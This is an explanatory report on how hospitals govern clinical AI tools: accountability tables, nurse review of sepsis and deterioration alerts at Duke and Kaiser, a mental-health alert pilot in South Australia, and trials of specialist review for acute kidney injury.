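
### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) on 17 September 2025, according to CHAI (2025). Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* has seven elements:

1. AI policies and governance structures.
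2. Patient privacy and transparency, including telling patients when AI directly affects their care.
3. Data security and limits on how vendors may use exported data.
4. Ongoing quality monitoring, with more frequent checks for tools that are closer to clinical decisions.
5. Voluntary, confidential reporting of AI safety events to an independent organisation.
6. Risk and bias assessment, both before a tool goes live and while staff use it.
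7. Education and training, including training for particular jobs.

The two organisations want each hospital to designate one or more people with technology expertise, ideally in AI, to lead its use of AI. Somebody focused on AI quality and safety should take part in event reporting. Local policies should identify who monitors the tools, and the hospital should discuss that responsibility with the vendor when it buys one. The board should receive regular updates on AI use and its outcomes. Hospitals can use their existing quality, safety and compliance structures instead of setting up a separate AI team.

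The guidance does not call for an accountable owner for each tool. It also does not specify who may switch a tool off, how quickly staff must respond to a fault, or whether the person who leads AI needs clinical training. A hospital could follow every recommendation with one technology director, a quarterly committee and a monitoring policy that names "the radiology department", and still have nobody to call when a tool fails at the weekend. The flexibility does help small hospitals, which could not fill a long list of mandatory posts.

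In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work. According to Hooper Lundy, a health law firm, it covers many of the same topics in five areas: governing AI, handling data, limiting risk and bias, checking that tools are safe and work well, and informing and training people.

The programme assesses the organisation and does not certify individual products, as Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports. A certified hospital can therefore still be using a poor sepsis model, though it should be more likely to detect the problem. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. It is too early to know whether certified hospitals catch faults sooner than others. For someone setting up an intermediary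 role, the programme is most useful as a list of duties to assign.

### Who evaluates predictive AI in US hospitals

The best figures come from a survey that the American Hospital Association runs with the federal health IT office. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Among those users, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy on local data, 74% had evaluated some for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after launch. Fewer had done so for all or most of their models, with 71% checking accuracy, 57% checking bias and 58% evaluating or monitoring after launch.

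The differences between hospitals are large:

| Type of hospital, 2024 | Uses predictive AI | Evaluates accuracy | Evaluates bias | Monitors after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

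The last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI, and they appear to count those that evaluated all or most of their models. Small hospitals do less checking than large ones, but belonging to a system makes a bigger difference than size. Monitoring rates differ by 12 percentage points between the smallest and largest hospitals and by 24 points between independent hospitals and members of a system, probably because a system can pay for one committee and one team of analysts and share them among all its hospitals.

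The 2024 survey also asked, for the first time, who was accountable for evaluating models, and hospitals could choose more than one answer. The most common answer was a committee for predictive AI (66%), followed by division or department leaders (60%), a general decision-support committee (56%), a senior executive such as the chief information officer (55%) and IT staff (41%). Most hospitals (74%) chose at least two of these, 38% chose at least four, and 3% chose none.

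Chang and colleagues compare this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a financial model. The comparison holds only if each group in the hospital has a different job. If a department leader checks whether staff use a model properly and a committee checks its accuracy, each adds a safeguard, but if both are accountable for accuracy, each may leave it to the other. The survey results don't show which arrangement a hospital has. Because the questions were about the "hospital or health care system", a small hospital could also count a committee at a distant head office.

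The person who knew most about each hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer, answered the survey. Even so, 18% said they didn't know what share of models their hospital monitored after launch. Nurses who receive a model's alerts at those hospitals probably don't know whether anyone monitors it either. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and those that take governance seriously may have been more likely to do so. The researchers weighted the results for size, ownership and similar characteristics, but weighting can't fully correct for such a bias.

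These figures are also getting old. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their electronic records in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. The *2026 American Hospital Association Information Technology (IT) Survey* includes questions about AI again, so newer results should follow.

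### England, the Veterans Health Administration and small clinics

In England, the national standard DCB0160 requires organisations that deploy health IT in the National Health Service to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. The officer oversees a hazard log, which lists the ways a system could harm patients and what the organisation has done about each one, and approves a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Senior management then decides whether to deploy the system.

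For a brain-bleed tool, one entry in the log might be "tool misses a bleed and moves the scan down the reading list". The safety measure could be a maximum wait for unflagged emergency scans, with a named person who checks that the limit works. Keeping the log forces staff to think about failures before launch, which a general committee can easily neglect to do. But the officer covers all health IT and may be responsible for dozens of systems, so each tool still needs an accountable owner. An officer who is good at analysing hazards may also have little experience of measuring drift. The hospital still has to decide who can pause the tool at night.

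The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, must follow federal rules as well as its own. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on AI, M-25-21, requires large agencies to have a chief AI officer and a governance board. For "high-impact" AI, which includes many medical uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They must stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements and has no waiver. This shutdown rule is much clearer than anything in the Joint Commission's guidance, but a department far from the ward applies it.

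VHA also has a local intermediary role in its REACH VET programme, which uses a statistical model to identify the patients at highest risk of suicide. Each medical centre has a coordinator who receives the list and finds the right clinician for each veteran. The clinician then reviews the veteran's care and contacts the veteran. Both have defined tasks, so a patient on the list is unlikely to be missed because everyone assumed someone else was responsible.

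VHA's handling of chatbots was less orderly. In January 2026 the department's inspector general warned that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of the generative AI chat tools its clinicians were using. VHA had a chief AI officer and a governance board, but the officials who authorised the tools had not coordinated with its well-known National Center for Patient Safety.

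A clinic with six physicians can't staff a committee, but it can make one physician accountable for all its AI, with the practice manager as deputy. Their first job is to list the tools, which is hard because some arrive as updates to the records software. They can then discuss problems at an existing staff meeting and keep the vendor's emergency number where the receptionist can find it. The Joint Commission and CHAI accept that vendors can do some of the monitoring.

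Small clinics also see too few cases to tell a good tool from a poor one reliably in a year, and better organisation won't solve this. Suppose a clinic sees 20 patients a year with the condition that its tool should detect. A tool with 90% sensitivity would miss about two of them, and a tool with 75% sensitivity about five. Such a clinic has to depend on results from a larger network or the vendor, and to take each missed case seriously. In England, a small practice can also use another organisation's clinical safety officer.

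### Agents that act on their own

Most of these arrangements assume that a tool gives advice and then a person acts. An AI agent acts on its own, so a wrong decision may reach the patient before anyone can intervene. In October 2026 the AMA released a governance framework for agents that perform clinical functions. Its principle is that agents must be supported by evidence and keep performing well, according to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026). Its four questions concern the tasks an agent may perform, the situations in which it may perform them and who is accountable for its actions. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also intends the questions to guide liability and licensure.

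The AMA cannot impose this on hospitals, but a hospital can apply the same approach. For example, it could first let an agent draft prescription renewals for a pharmacist to approve, then let the agent renew a short list of low-risk drugs by itself if the pharmacist almost never had to correct it. Someone who isn't counting on the agent to save staff time should decide when the evidence is good enough.

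Shutdown is more urgent for an agent than for a tool that only flags scans. A radiologist reviews a flag before anyone acts on it, but a malfunctioning agent may keep renewing prescriptions while staff look for its owner. The hospital therefore needs automatic limits, such as a maximum number of renewals per hour, and someone on every shift who can stop the agent. A pharmacist then has to find and correct the errors it has already made.

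### A responsibility table for a brain-bleed tool

*From scanner to scalpel*, a paper on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, argues that hospitals should assign responsibilities across the whole life of a tool. The simplest way to do this is with a table, like the one below for a hypothetical large hospital. Its tool checks emergency head CTs for bleeding and moves suspicious scans up the reading list. The head of neuroradiology is the accountable owner.

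| Task | Who answers for it | Who else takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Chair of the AI committee | The owner makes the clinical case; legal and purchasing staff review the contract | Decide whether to buy the tool and for which patients |
| Local validation | Decision support specialist | Two radiologists establish the right answer for each test scan | Test the tool on past scans and report missed bleeds and false flags |
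| Threshold | Accountable owner | The specialist compares the options; radiologists and emergency physicians comment | Choose the setting and a date to review it |
| Receipt of flags | Radiologist on duty, named on the rota | The reading-room assistant phones if a flagged scan is unopened after ten minutes | Open the scan and call the treating team if there is a bleed |
| Disagreement | Radiologist reading the scan | A second radiologist, on request | Issue the report and record why the flag was wrong |
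| Monitoring | Decision support specialist | IT staff give notice of scanner and software changes | Compare flags with final reports every month and after each upgrade |
| Incident reports | Patient safety manager | Any member of staff can report; the owner investigates | Decide how serious the event was and tell the vendor and any outside body |
| Shutdown | Accountable owner | The radiologist on duty and the specialist can pause the tool; the committee can withdraw it | Decide when it is safe to restart |

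Each row has one person in the second column, who in practice needs a deputy for holidays and illness. The table is a version of the RACI chart used in project management, which separates the people who do a task from the one who is accountable for it.

The threshold row shows why the other columns matter. Suppose the hospital scans 60 heads a day and six of them have a bleed. At the first setting, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the tool correctly flags 5.4 scans a day and wrongly flags 2.7. At a more cautious setting, with 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity, it correctly flags 5.7 and wrongly flags about 6.5. Over a week, the more cautious setting adds two correct flags and about 26 false ones. An emergency physician may think that worthwhile, but the radiologist who has to open those scans may disagree. The owner should hear from both before choosing. Some developers fix the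 threshold, in which case the owner can only accept it or reject the tool.

Suppose that engineers upgrade a scanner on a Friday evening, and the tool can't read the new image format. By Saturday evening it has flagged nothing for 24 hours. The tool averages eight flags a day, so this would happen by chance about once in 3,000 days. The hospital has already made a day without flags a reason to pause the tool, so the radiologist on duty can pause it without doing that calculation. The radiologist then asks colleagues to read all emergency head CTs before other scans and files an incident report. On Monday the specialist finds the cause, and the owner restarts the tool only after it has passed a test on scans from the upgraded scanner.

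Tables like this usually go wrong in one of two ways. In one, no specific person is responsible for a task, often because the table assigns it to a department or a vendor. Suppose the table assigns monitoring to the vendor. The vendor can see whether its software is running, but it doesn't receive the radiologists' final reports, so it can't tell which flags were wrong. This time, the upgrade causes a subtler fault that lowers sensitivity from 90% to 75%, so the tool misses about ten bleeds a week instead of four. If ten radiologists share the reading, each sees about one missed bleed a week, up from one every two or three weeks. None of them is likely to notice the change, and nobody has the job of adding up their cases.

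The opposite fault is to give a task several owners. Suppose the threshold row lists radiology, emergency medicine and IT. After a missed bleed, an emergency physician asks IT to make the tool more sensitive, and IT agrees. Nobody tells the radiologists, who see their false flags more than double and begin to dismiss flags quickly. A month later, the head of radiology has the old setting restored, but the emergency department still believes it has the extra protection. Everyone acted within their authority, so the table caused the problem. The hospital can fix it by naming one person to decide and listing the others as people who must be consulted and informed.

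Before the tool goes live, a hospital can check for both faults by separately asking each person listed in the table who would respond if the tool stopped producing output at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The table needs more work if they give different names or name a department.

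## Reviewing alerts and passing them on

An alert reviewer works in a set order. The reviewer receives the alert, reads the patient's record, judges whether the alert adds anything new, contacts the right clinician, records the response, follows up, and reports errors to the tool's accountable owner. Researchers have studied this work closely at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, where nurses review sepsis warnings, and at a community mental health service in South Australia, where a nurse coordinated the response to alerts about missed medication.

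### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke had already tried sending warnings straight to the staff treating the patient. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) report in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that one pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. For its next tool, Sepsis Watch, the hospital had a small group of nurses screen the warnings and phone the emergency physicians.

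The nurses came from the rapid response team, which treats hospital patients who are getting worse. From 5 November 2018, one of them on each shift monitored the emergency department on a tablet, alongside other duties around the hospital. A black card meant a patient already met the hospital's criteria for sepsis. A red card meant the model put the risk above 60%, a threshold at which about one warning in five was correct. On an average day about 14 patients met the criteria and 7 were at high risk, according to Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*.

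The nurse had to phone the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient, about every red or black card. If the physician agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse moved the card to a treatment list and tracked the care. If not, the card went to a list of screened patients. The nurse could not diagnose sepsis, order treatment or close a warning without that call.

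The hospital also had to change whom the nurses reported to. They had been cardiac intensive care nurses under cardiology, a department with no particular responsibility for sepsis. *The algorithm journey map* (Boag, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the hospital moved them into a new "patient response program" that was responsible for the quality of sepsis care. Without the move, their managers would have had little reason to protect time for the tool. The project team had dealt mostly with physician leaders and discovered late in its preparations that nursing leaders controlled the staff and training it needed.

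### Receiving the alert and reading the record

A remote reviewer can cover more patients than a reviewer on the ward, but can't go and look at them. At UCHealth in Colorado, remote nurses monitor the vital signs of up to 500 patients at once and contact the bedside staff if an alert needs action, according to AONL's *UC Health uses remote nurses to monitor AI-driven sepsis alerts*. Kaiser Permanente also uses remote nurses.

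Duke has the reviewer work on the ward for its newer deterioration tool, which covers patients who need closer monitoring than an ordinary ward provides. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026) reports about 12 notifications a day at the main hospital and 2 a day at Duke Raleigh Hospital. At Raleigh, a nurse who makes rounds of high-risk patients gets a page, reads the record and then examines the patient briefly. Two bedside visits a day are easy to fit in but twenty would be much harder, so where the reviewer can work depends partly on the number of alerts.

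The hospital also has to choose whether a nurse or a physician reviews the alerts. A physician can change the treatment without convincing anyone else, but usually has less time. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes an emergency department that sent its alerts to nurses. The alerts appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, which nurses did more often than physicians. A physician there might have 15 to 20 patients and could miss an alert.

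At Duke, the nurses began reading each patient's chart before they phoned, a step the designers had not included. They checked the reason for the visit, medical history, laboratory results, vital signs and medication, and especially the emergency staff's notes. Reading the chart prepared them for the physician's questions. It was also their only view of the patient, because they worked remotely.

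*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. Some nurses felt uncomfortable phoning about patients who had just arrived, because their charts contained very little, so they waited for more results. That is understandable, but the delay uses up the early warning the hospital bought the tool for. A written limit on the wait would help. Once it passed, the nurse would phone anyway and say what information was missing.

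### Deciding whether the alert is news

A warning is of little use to a physician who is already treating the condition. Physicians' own orders seem to have triggered some Sepsis Watch warnings, because the model's inputs included tests and treatments. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a phone call an hour later. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call when the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

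That change let the nurses close an alert without telling the physician. In the emergency department that sent its alerts to nurses, the nurses had much more power to filter them. They decided whether a physician needed to know, and passed on about 55% of alerts.

The safety of filtering depends on how many correct alerts the reviewer withholds. Suppose a tool sends 100 alerts, 20 of them correct, and the reviewer passes on 55. A skilled reviewer might pass on 19 of the 20 correct alerts, which would raise the positive predictive value of the alerts physicians receive from 20% to about 35%. A reviewer who chose at random would pass on about 11 correct alerts and withhold about 9. Physicians would receive 55 alerts in both cases, and the hospital could tell the two reviewers apart only by checking what happened to the 45 patients whose alerts were withheld.

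A reviewer who only adds context passes on every alert, with a sentence or two about what the record shows. No correct alert gets lost, but the physician is interrupted just as often. Duke's sequence seems sensible, since its nurses began by phoning about every flagged patient and the hospital let them skip calls once it had learned from experience which ones were useless.

### Reaching the right clinician

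Duke's nurses used the patient's bed number to work out which physician to call. They phoned the attending physician rather than a resident (a doctor still in training) so that the call reached someone with the authority to decide. But the attending physician then had to find and tell the resident and the bedside nurse, which some physicians found burdensome in a busy department.

When a physician had already ordered treatment, the nurses at first phoned the charge nurse who managed arrivals and relied on the charge nurse to pass the message on. Early in the pilot, Duke had them phone the patient's bedside nurse instead. The bedside nurse is the one who can start antibiotics that have been ordered but are not yet running.

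At Raleigh, the reviewing nurse decides whom to contact based on what they find at the bedside. According to DIHI, if the patient is actively deteriorating, the reviewing nurse calls the rapid response team and confers with the attending physician. If the patient's condition is worrying but not actively deteriorating, the reviewing nurse tells the bedside nurse and the physician listed as the first to call.

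Sometimes the reviewer can't reach a physician. A Duke nurse described waiting an hour or two for one who was busy resuscitating another patient. That wait could use up all the warning a sepsis model gives, so the reviewer needs a second person to call and a limit on how long to wait before calling them.

The procedure should also cover disagreement between nurse and physician. Duke's nurses generally accepted the physician's answer, since the physician had seen the patient and they had not. One said that telling a physician to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well". Deferring is usually right when four in five red cards are false alarms. But the procedure should already say which other senior doctor the nurse can ask if the nurse still thinks the patient is in danger.

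### Recording, following up and reporting errors

When a physician confirmed that a patient needed treatment, the Duke nurse wrote a "significant event note" in the patient's record. The team that later admitted the patient could use the note to see which steps remained. For other patients, the nurse could add only a short comment in the app. At first, comments were limited to 80 characters and could be added only when moving a card between lists. Duke later raised the limit to 200 characters and allowed comments on any patient. Recording a reason is at least as important for a closed alert as for a confirmed one, because no treatment will follow to show that someone reviewed it.

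Clinicians at Duke believed that most failures in sepsis care came after someone had recognised the illness. In Sendak and colleagues' six months of baseline data, 90% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department had blood cultures taken within three hours, but only 62% had antibiotics in that time. Just 51% had both of these and a test for lactate, which rises when organs are short of oxygen. Sepsis Watch therefore listed each item of treatment, so that the nurse could see what was missing and phone about it. A later version distinguished between items that a physician had ordered and items that staff had completed.

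At Raleigh, the nurse follows up by keeping the patient on the rounding list for the next 24 hours, and sees the patient again even if the tool sends no more alerts.

The last step is to tell the tool's owner about errors. Duke put a two-minute feedback survey on the tablet, and a committee of nurses, physicians and technical staff met monthly to discuss problems and individual cases. Sepsis Watch had two owners, the physician who championed it and a project manager, so the nurses had to know which of them was responsible for what.

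Reviewers can report false alarms, but they rarely see the patients the tool missed, so physicians have to report those cases. One emergency physician recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. Several physicians also asked to hear about patients whose sepsis they had missed and the tool had caught.

### The persuasion that nobody wrote down

Before Sepsis Watch, the rapid response nurses had little contact with the emergency physicians. After it was introduced, they phoned those physicians about patients the nurses had never seen. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins use the term "repair work" for mending relationships and routines that a new tool has disrupted. They found that the nurses did most of this work, and that such work is often hidden and undervalued.

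The early calls were difficult. Some physicians asked who the nurse was and whether the call was related to a lawsuit. They feared a malpractice claim if they dismissed a warning and the patient then developed sepsis. Others asked why the model had flagged a patient who looked well. Dina Sarro, a Duke nurse quoted in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, could not give them a good answer "because it's based on an algorithm".

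The nurses worked out their own ways of phoning physicians. They grouped several patients from the same part of the department into one call, and avoided calling at the end of a shift. Many opened by asking how the physician was, partly to find out whether it was a bad moment. They named the patient and the bed, mentioned a test or drug the physician had already ordered, and asked whether the physician was thinking about sepsis. Mentioning the order showed that they had checked the chart before calling. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they used what they knew of the team's schedules.

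Duke's weekly reports counted the patients on each list, how long patients waited for review and the treatments staff completed, but left out all of this work. A manager who read only those figures could easily think the job consisted of looking at a screen and making a short call. A nurse new to the role would get the tablet and the phone numbers, but would have to learn from colleagues how to use them. Duke recognised part of the work by creating a full-time post to help frontline staff and liaise with the many departments involved.

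Tact can also hide a fault in the procedure. The physicians complained most about calls that gave them no new information, and many thought that an emergency department like theirs already recognised sepsis well. If they were right, some of the calls the nurses were making so tactfully were unnecessary, and it would have been better to drop those calls than to make them more politely. The baseline figures give the physicians some support on recognition, since nearly all the patients had blood cultures taken promptly, but the figures for treatment were much worse.

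Physicians also said they paid attention to a person on the phone when they would have ignored a pop-up. One described becoming more watchful for sepsis while expecting the next call. Royer (2020), summarizing *Repairing Innovation*, notes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether these reminders, rather than the app's alerts, had improved care. A hospital can't answer that question if it only compares using both the tool and the nurse with using neither.

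Most of the published detail comes from people who built or ran Sepsis Watch, and four of the 15 staff Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped design it. This may make the nurses' enthusiasm look more widespread than it was. The complaints are more convincing because the team had little reason to exaggerate them.

### The AI² coordinator in South Australia

The South Australian service cared for people with severe mental illness who lived at home. In 2019 and 2020 it piloted Actionable Intime Insights (AI²), which, despite its name, was a rule-based tool. The tool used claims data in My Health Record, Australia's national electronic health record, and sent an alert when a patient had not refilled a prescription or had missed a six-monthly review with a general practitioner. The aim was to reach people after they stopped their medication but before they relapsed.

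van Kasteren, Strobel and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Decision Support For Community Mental Health Services*, followed the pilot from the inside. The plan was for every clinician to sign up, check the alerts and phone patients. All of them except the site psychiatrist refused. Their main worry was that seeing an alert would create a duty to act on it. "If you find out something, what is your obligation," one asked, and added that there was no such problem for a clinician who didn't look.

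They also objected because the service was used to helping people who came to it, and many of the alerts were about patients it had already discharged. Social workers feared that checking up on voluntary patients would damage those patients' trust. Some staff thought patients had never expected anyone to use their national record in this way, and one mentioned "Big Brother".

The psychiatrist, who was also on the research team, therefore reviewed the alerts alone. The first batch was overwhelming because the tool had loaded two years of data for current and former patients. The psychiatrist narrowed the alerts to current patients and those discharged in the previous six months. Attempts to hand the reviewing to an emergency triage service and to a regional nurse both failed.

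In October 2019 managers decided to appoint an "AI² coordinator", and a senior nurse took the job. They discussed adding one day a week (0.2 of a full-time post), but the service never funded it because of priorities set outside the team. The psychiatrist logged in, chose the patients who needed a call, and emailed the coordinator a screenshot of each one's history with brief notes. The coordinator phoned the patients but couldn't call everyone without extra hours, so case managers took over the calls to their own patients and the coordinator kept those who had no case manager. The coordinator also gathered the results and entered them in the tool.

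Two practical steps helped. The team agreed to record each call to a former patient as a "referral episode", the entry it already used when police or neighbours raised a concern, so staff had a familiar way to document the calls. The coordinator also stood beside colleagues, looked at the screenshot with them and explained what to say on the phone.

By the end of the pilot, staff had contacted or tried to contact 242 patients. By July 2020, attitudes had changed considerably and colleagues treated the calls as ordinary work. The coordinator's example probably helped, as did finding that patients didn't mind being phoned. But a more directive team leader had also arrived, and the study can't show how much each of these contributed. Its evidence that patients felt reassured comes from staff, since the researchers interviewed no patients.

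Only a few of the alerts that staff followed up revealed that a patient had stopped medication without supervision. In other cases, the patient was in hospital or in custody, where the national record didn't show their prescriptions. Some pharmacies had also been slow to upload data, and sometimes the case manager already knew. One clinician increasingly felt there was "very little return for the effort". The study didn't measure the effect on outcomes, so it can't show whether the few useful calls prevented a relapse.

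The most useful part of AI² may have been the patient history that appeared beside the alerts. Staff said they could spend half a day phoning general practitioners to find out what medicines three or four patients were taking. The regional health authority later required clinicians to consult the history at 90-day and discharge reviews. Clinicians who had refused to sign up because of the alerts had gone without the history. A hospital could avoid this by letting staff open the history without making them responsible for the alerts.

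### How the work goes wrong

**Unfunded hours** rarely cause an obvious failure, because staff fit in what they can. At Duke, the project team also gave tablets to the nurses who coordinated patient flow in the emergency department. A few months later, the team learned that the nurses had been too busy with other duties to use the tablets, even though the tool was running normally. This kind of problem shows up in how long alerts wait before anyone opens them, broken down by hour of the day. Duke's committee tracked the median wait and when new patients appeared, which could show that one nurse had too much to do on certain shifts.

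Resentment among senior staff is harder to measure. An emergency physician at Duke said every phone call from the nurses was "completely disruptive to workflow". A nurse who expects that reaction may delay a call or group it with others. Grouping means fewer interruptions for the physician, but the first patient's alert isn't passed on until the last one is ready. A growing gap between a nurse opening a chart and making the call suggests resentment, as does a physician rejecting every alert within seconds. The usual remedies are to brief physicians before launch and to stop making calls that give them no useful information.

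**Alerts can disappear** without a trace unless someone counts them. The first version of Sepsis Watch let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours, and Duke removed that option to keep every patient visible. The Raleigh nurses' leaders now compare the number of pages with the number of notes. They expect some difference, because patients often set off more than one page and a nurse may reasonably write one note for several. At Duke's main hospital, there were 4,517 notifications for 1,815 patients, or about 2.5 each. A patient with pages but no note is more worrying. Listing those patients and having a second nurse check a sample each month would show whether reviewers are closing alerts for good reasons or running out of time.

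A process that depends on one person can seem successful while that person is at work. In South Australia, the process began with one psychiatrist, who worked at the site two days a week, logging in and emailing screenshots. Anyone checking the login record would have seen the problem immediately. Duke avoided it on the front line by training a group of nurses, who handed over the tablet every 12 hours. Its leadership was less well protected, because the physician who had championed Sepsis Watch became director of the nurses' new programme and remained one of the tool's two owners. If that physician had resigned, both the nurses and the tool could have lost their main supporter.

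## Whether reviewing alerts improves patient outcomes

The main evidence that alert review saves lives comes from Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, where remote nurses screen warnings that a ward patient is getting worse. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied the programme, called Advance Alert Monitor, at 19 hospitals. Patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days if the programme was running. That figure is for the whole programme, and the nurses were only one part of it. Trials that come closer to testing the reviewer alone have mostly found no benefit to patients.

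### Kaiser's remote nurses

Every hour, Kaiser's tool uses vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses and time in hospital to estimate the risk that a patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. An alert goes out when that risk reaches 8%, which happens about once a day for every 35 patients. At this threshold, the tool misses about half of the patients who deteriorate (sensitivity 49%).

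Ward staff don't see the alerts, because Kaiser wanted to spare them alert fatigue. A specially trained remote nurse reads the patient's record and contacts the rapid response nurse at the hospital. That nurse does a standard assessment of the patient and calls the patient's physician, who can start a rescue protocol, ask for an urgent palliative care consultation, or both. The remote nurse then follows the patient's progress and checks that the hospital's staff complete each step.

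Kaiser's reviewers have an easier job than Duke's nurses, who phoned busy emergency physicians. They contact rapid response nurses, who work around the clock and have no patients of their own. The tool also gives 12 hours' warning, compared with about two from the Boston sepsis model, so reviewers can read the record carefully without using much of that time.

The study covered 43,949 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold. The programme was running in 15,487 of them. In the other 28,462 it had not started, so the researchers worked out afterwards when the tool would have sent an alert. The death rate within 30 days was 15.8% with the programme and 20.4% without it. After adjustment for age, severity of illness and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme, and reductions from 10% to 22% fit the data reasonably well (relative risk 0.84, 95%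 confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Escobar and colleagues estimate that the programme prevented about three deaths per 1,000 ward patients, or 520 a year.

Patients with alerts also went to intensive care less often (relative risk 0.91, interval 0.84 to 0.98) and left hospital sooner. The researchers worried that the attention to these patients might mean worse care for others, but they found no sign of this in the death rate of ward patients who never triggered an alert (0.97, interval 0.93 to 1.02).

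Deaths in hospital were 4.6 percentage points lower with the programme (9.8% against 14.4%), and deaths within 30 days, which include those after discharge, were lower by the same amount. There is therefore no sign in these raw figures that the programme, which encouraged palliative care, reduced deaths in hospital just by sending dying patients home or to a hospice.

### What the staggered start can rule out

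The 19 hospitals joined the programme one after another between August 2016 and January 2019, so for most of that time hospitals that had it could be compared with hospitals still waiting. This helps to rule out general improvements in treatment as the explanation for lower death rates, because those would also have lowered death rates at the waiting hospitals. Comparing each hospital with its own past would allow for the possibility that the early hospitals had always had lower death rates. Without the adjustments, the estimated reduction in death rates would be about 23% instead of 16%.

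Kaiser randomised the order of only the first three hospitals and scheduled the other 16 by geography and by when its implementation teams were free, so this was still not a stepped-wedge trial, in which chance decides the order. A well-organised hospital might have been easier to schedule early and might have been improving anyway. The late hospitals also contribute little evidence, as the last one had the programme for about six weeks and only 71 of the stays.

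The raw death rate was lower after the start date at all 19 hospitals, so one or two outstanding hospitals probably didn't produce the result. But each hospital got the score, the remote nurses, rapid response nurses who were free to respond, a standard assessment, a palliative care procedure and staff training at the same time, so the staggered start can't separate their effects. Escobar and colleagues write that they "cannot determine the exact causes of the observed associations".

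The researchers examined how the programme might have saved lives. If the nurses' calls had led to earlier treatment, some treatments should have become more common or vital-sign checks more frequent. Neither changed by a clinically important amount, so the researchers could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture as the cause.

### Specialists who sent advice about kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors usually detect from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024) reported a randomised trial of expert review at seven US hospitals. An alert about each new case went to a "kidney action team" of one physician and one pharmacist, who within an hour wrote advice for that patient on tests, fluids, potassium,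 acid balance and medication.

The trial randomised patients only after the team had written its advice. The tool ran and the reviewers did the same work for all 4,003 patients, but clinicians received the note for only half of them. This makes the trial a much cleaner test of the human contribution than Kaiser's study.

The advice did not help. Kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 19.8% of the group whose clinicians got the note and 18.4% of the usual-care group. The note group did worse by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from 1.1 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even the best result in that interval would be a relative improvement of only about 6%, so a benefit as large as Kaiser's is unlikely here.

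One reason may be that the notes changed little of what clinicians did. Clinicians carried out 33.8% of the recommendations they received within 24 hours. They took 24.3% of the recommended steps even when they never saw the recommendations, presumably because they had thought of the same steps. The notes therefore raised the rate by 9.5 percentage points (interval 8.1 to 11.0). With an average of 3.6 recommendations per patient, this amounts to about one extra step for every three patients.

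An in-person visit might persuade clinicians better than a note. In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) tested this at the University of Chicago, using a machine-learning score to find 180 patients at risk of kidney injury whose creatinine had not yet risen. Half received usual care. For the other half, a kidney specialist saw the patient, wrote a structured note and spoke to the treating team within six hours.

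The early visit again brought no benefit. The main measure was the rise in creatinine over the next week, which after adjustment was 0.08 mg/dL greater with the early visit than with usual care (interval roughly −0.06 to 0.22). Kidney injury developed in 42% of patients who had the early visit and 36% of the others. The trial was too small to show much about severe injury, since it could reliably detect only a reduction of at least about 62%.

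Treating teams fully followed 48% of the specialists' early advice, and 41% of the recommendations most likely to matter, which were about medicines, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. When specialists gave similar advice in ordinary consultations, mostly after the kidneys had begun to fail, teams fully followed it 68% of the time. The 68% figure is based on only 22 recommendations, but busy teams could plausibly put off advice about a problem the patient doesn't have yet. They could do so indefinitely because the specialists could not enter orders themselves.

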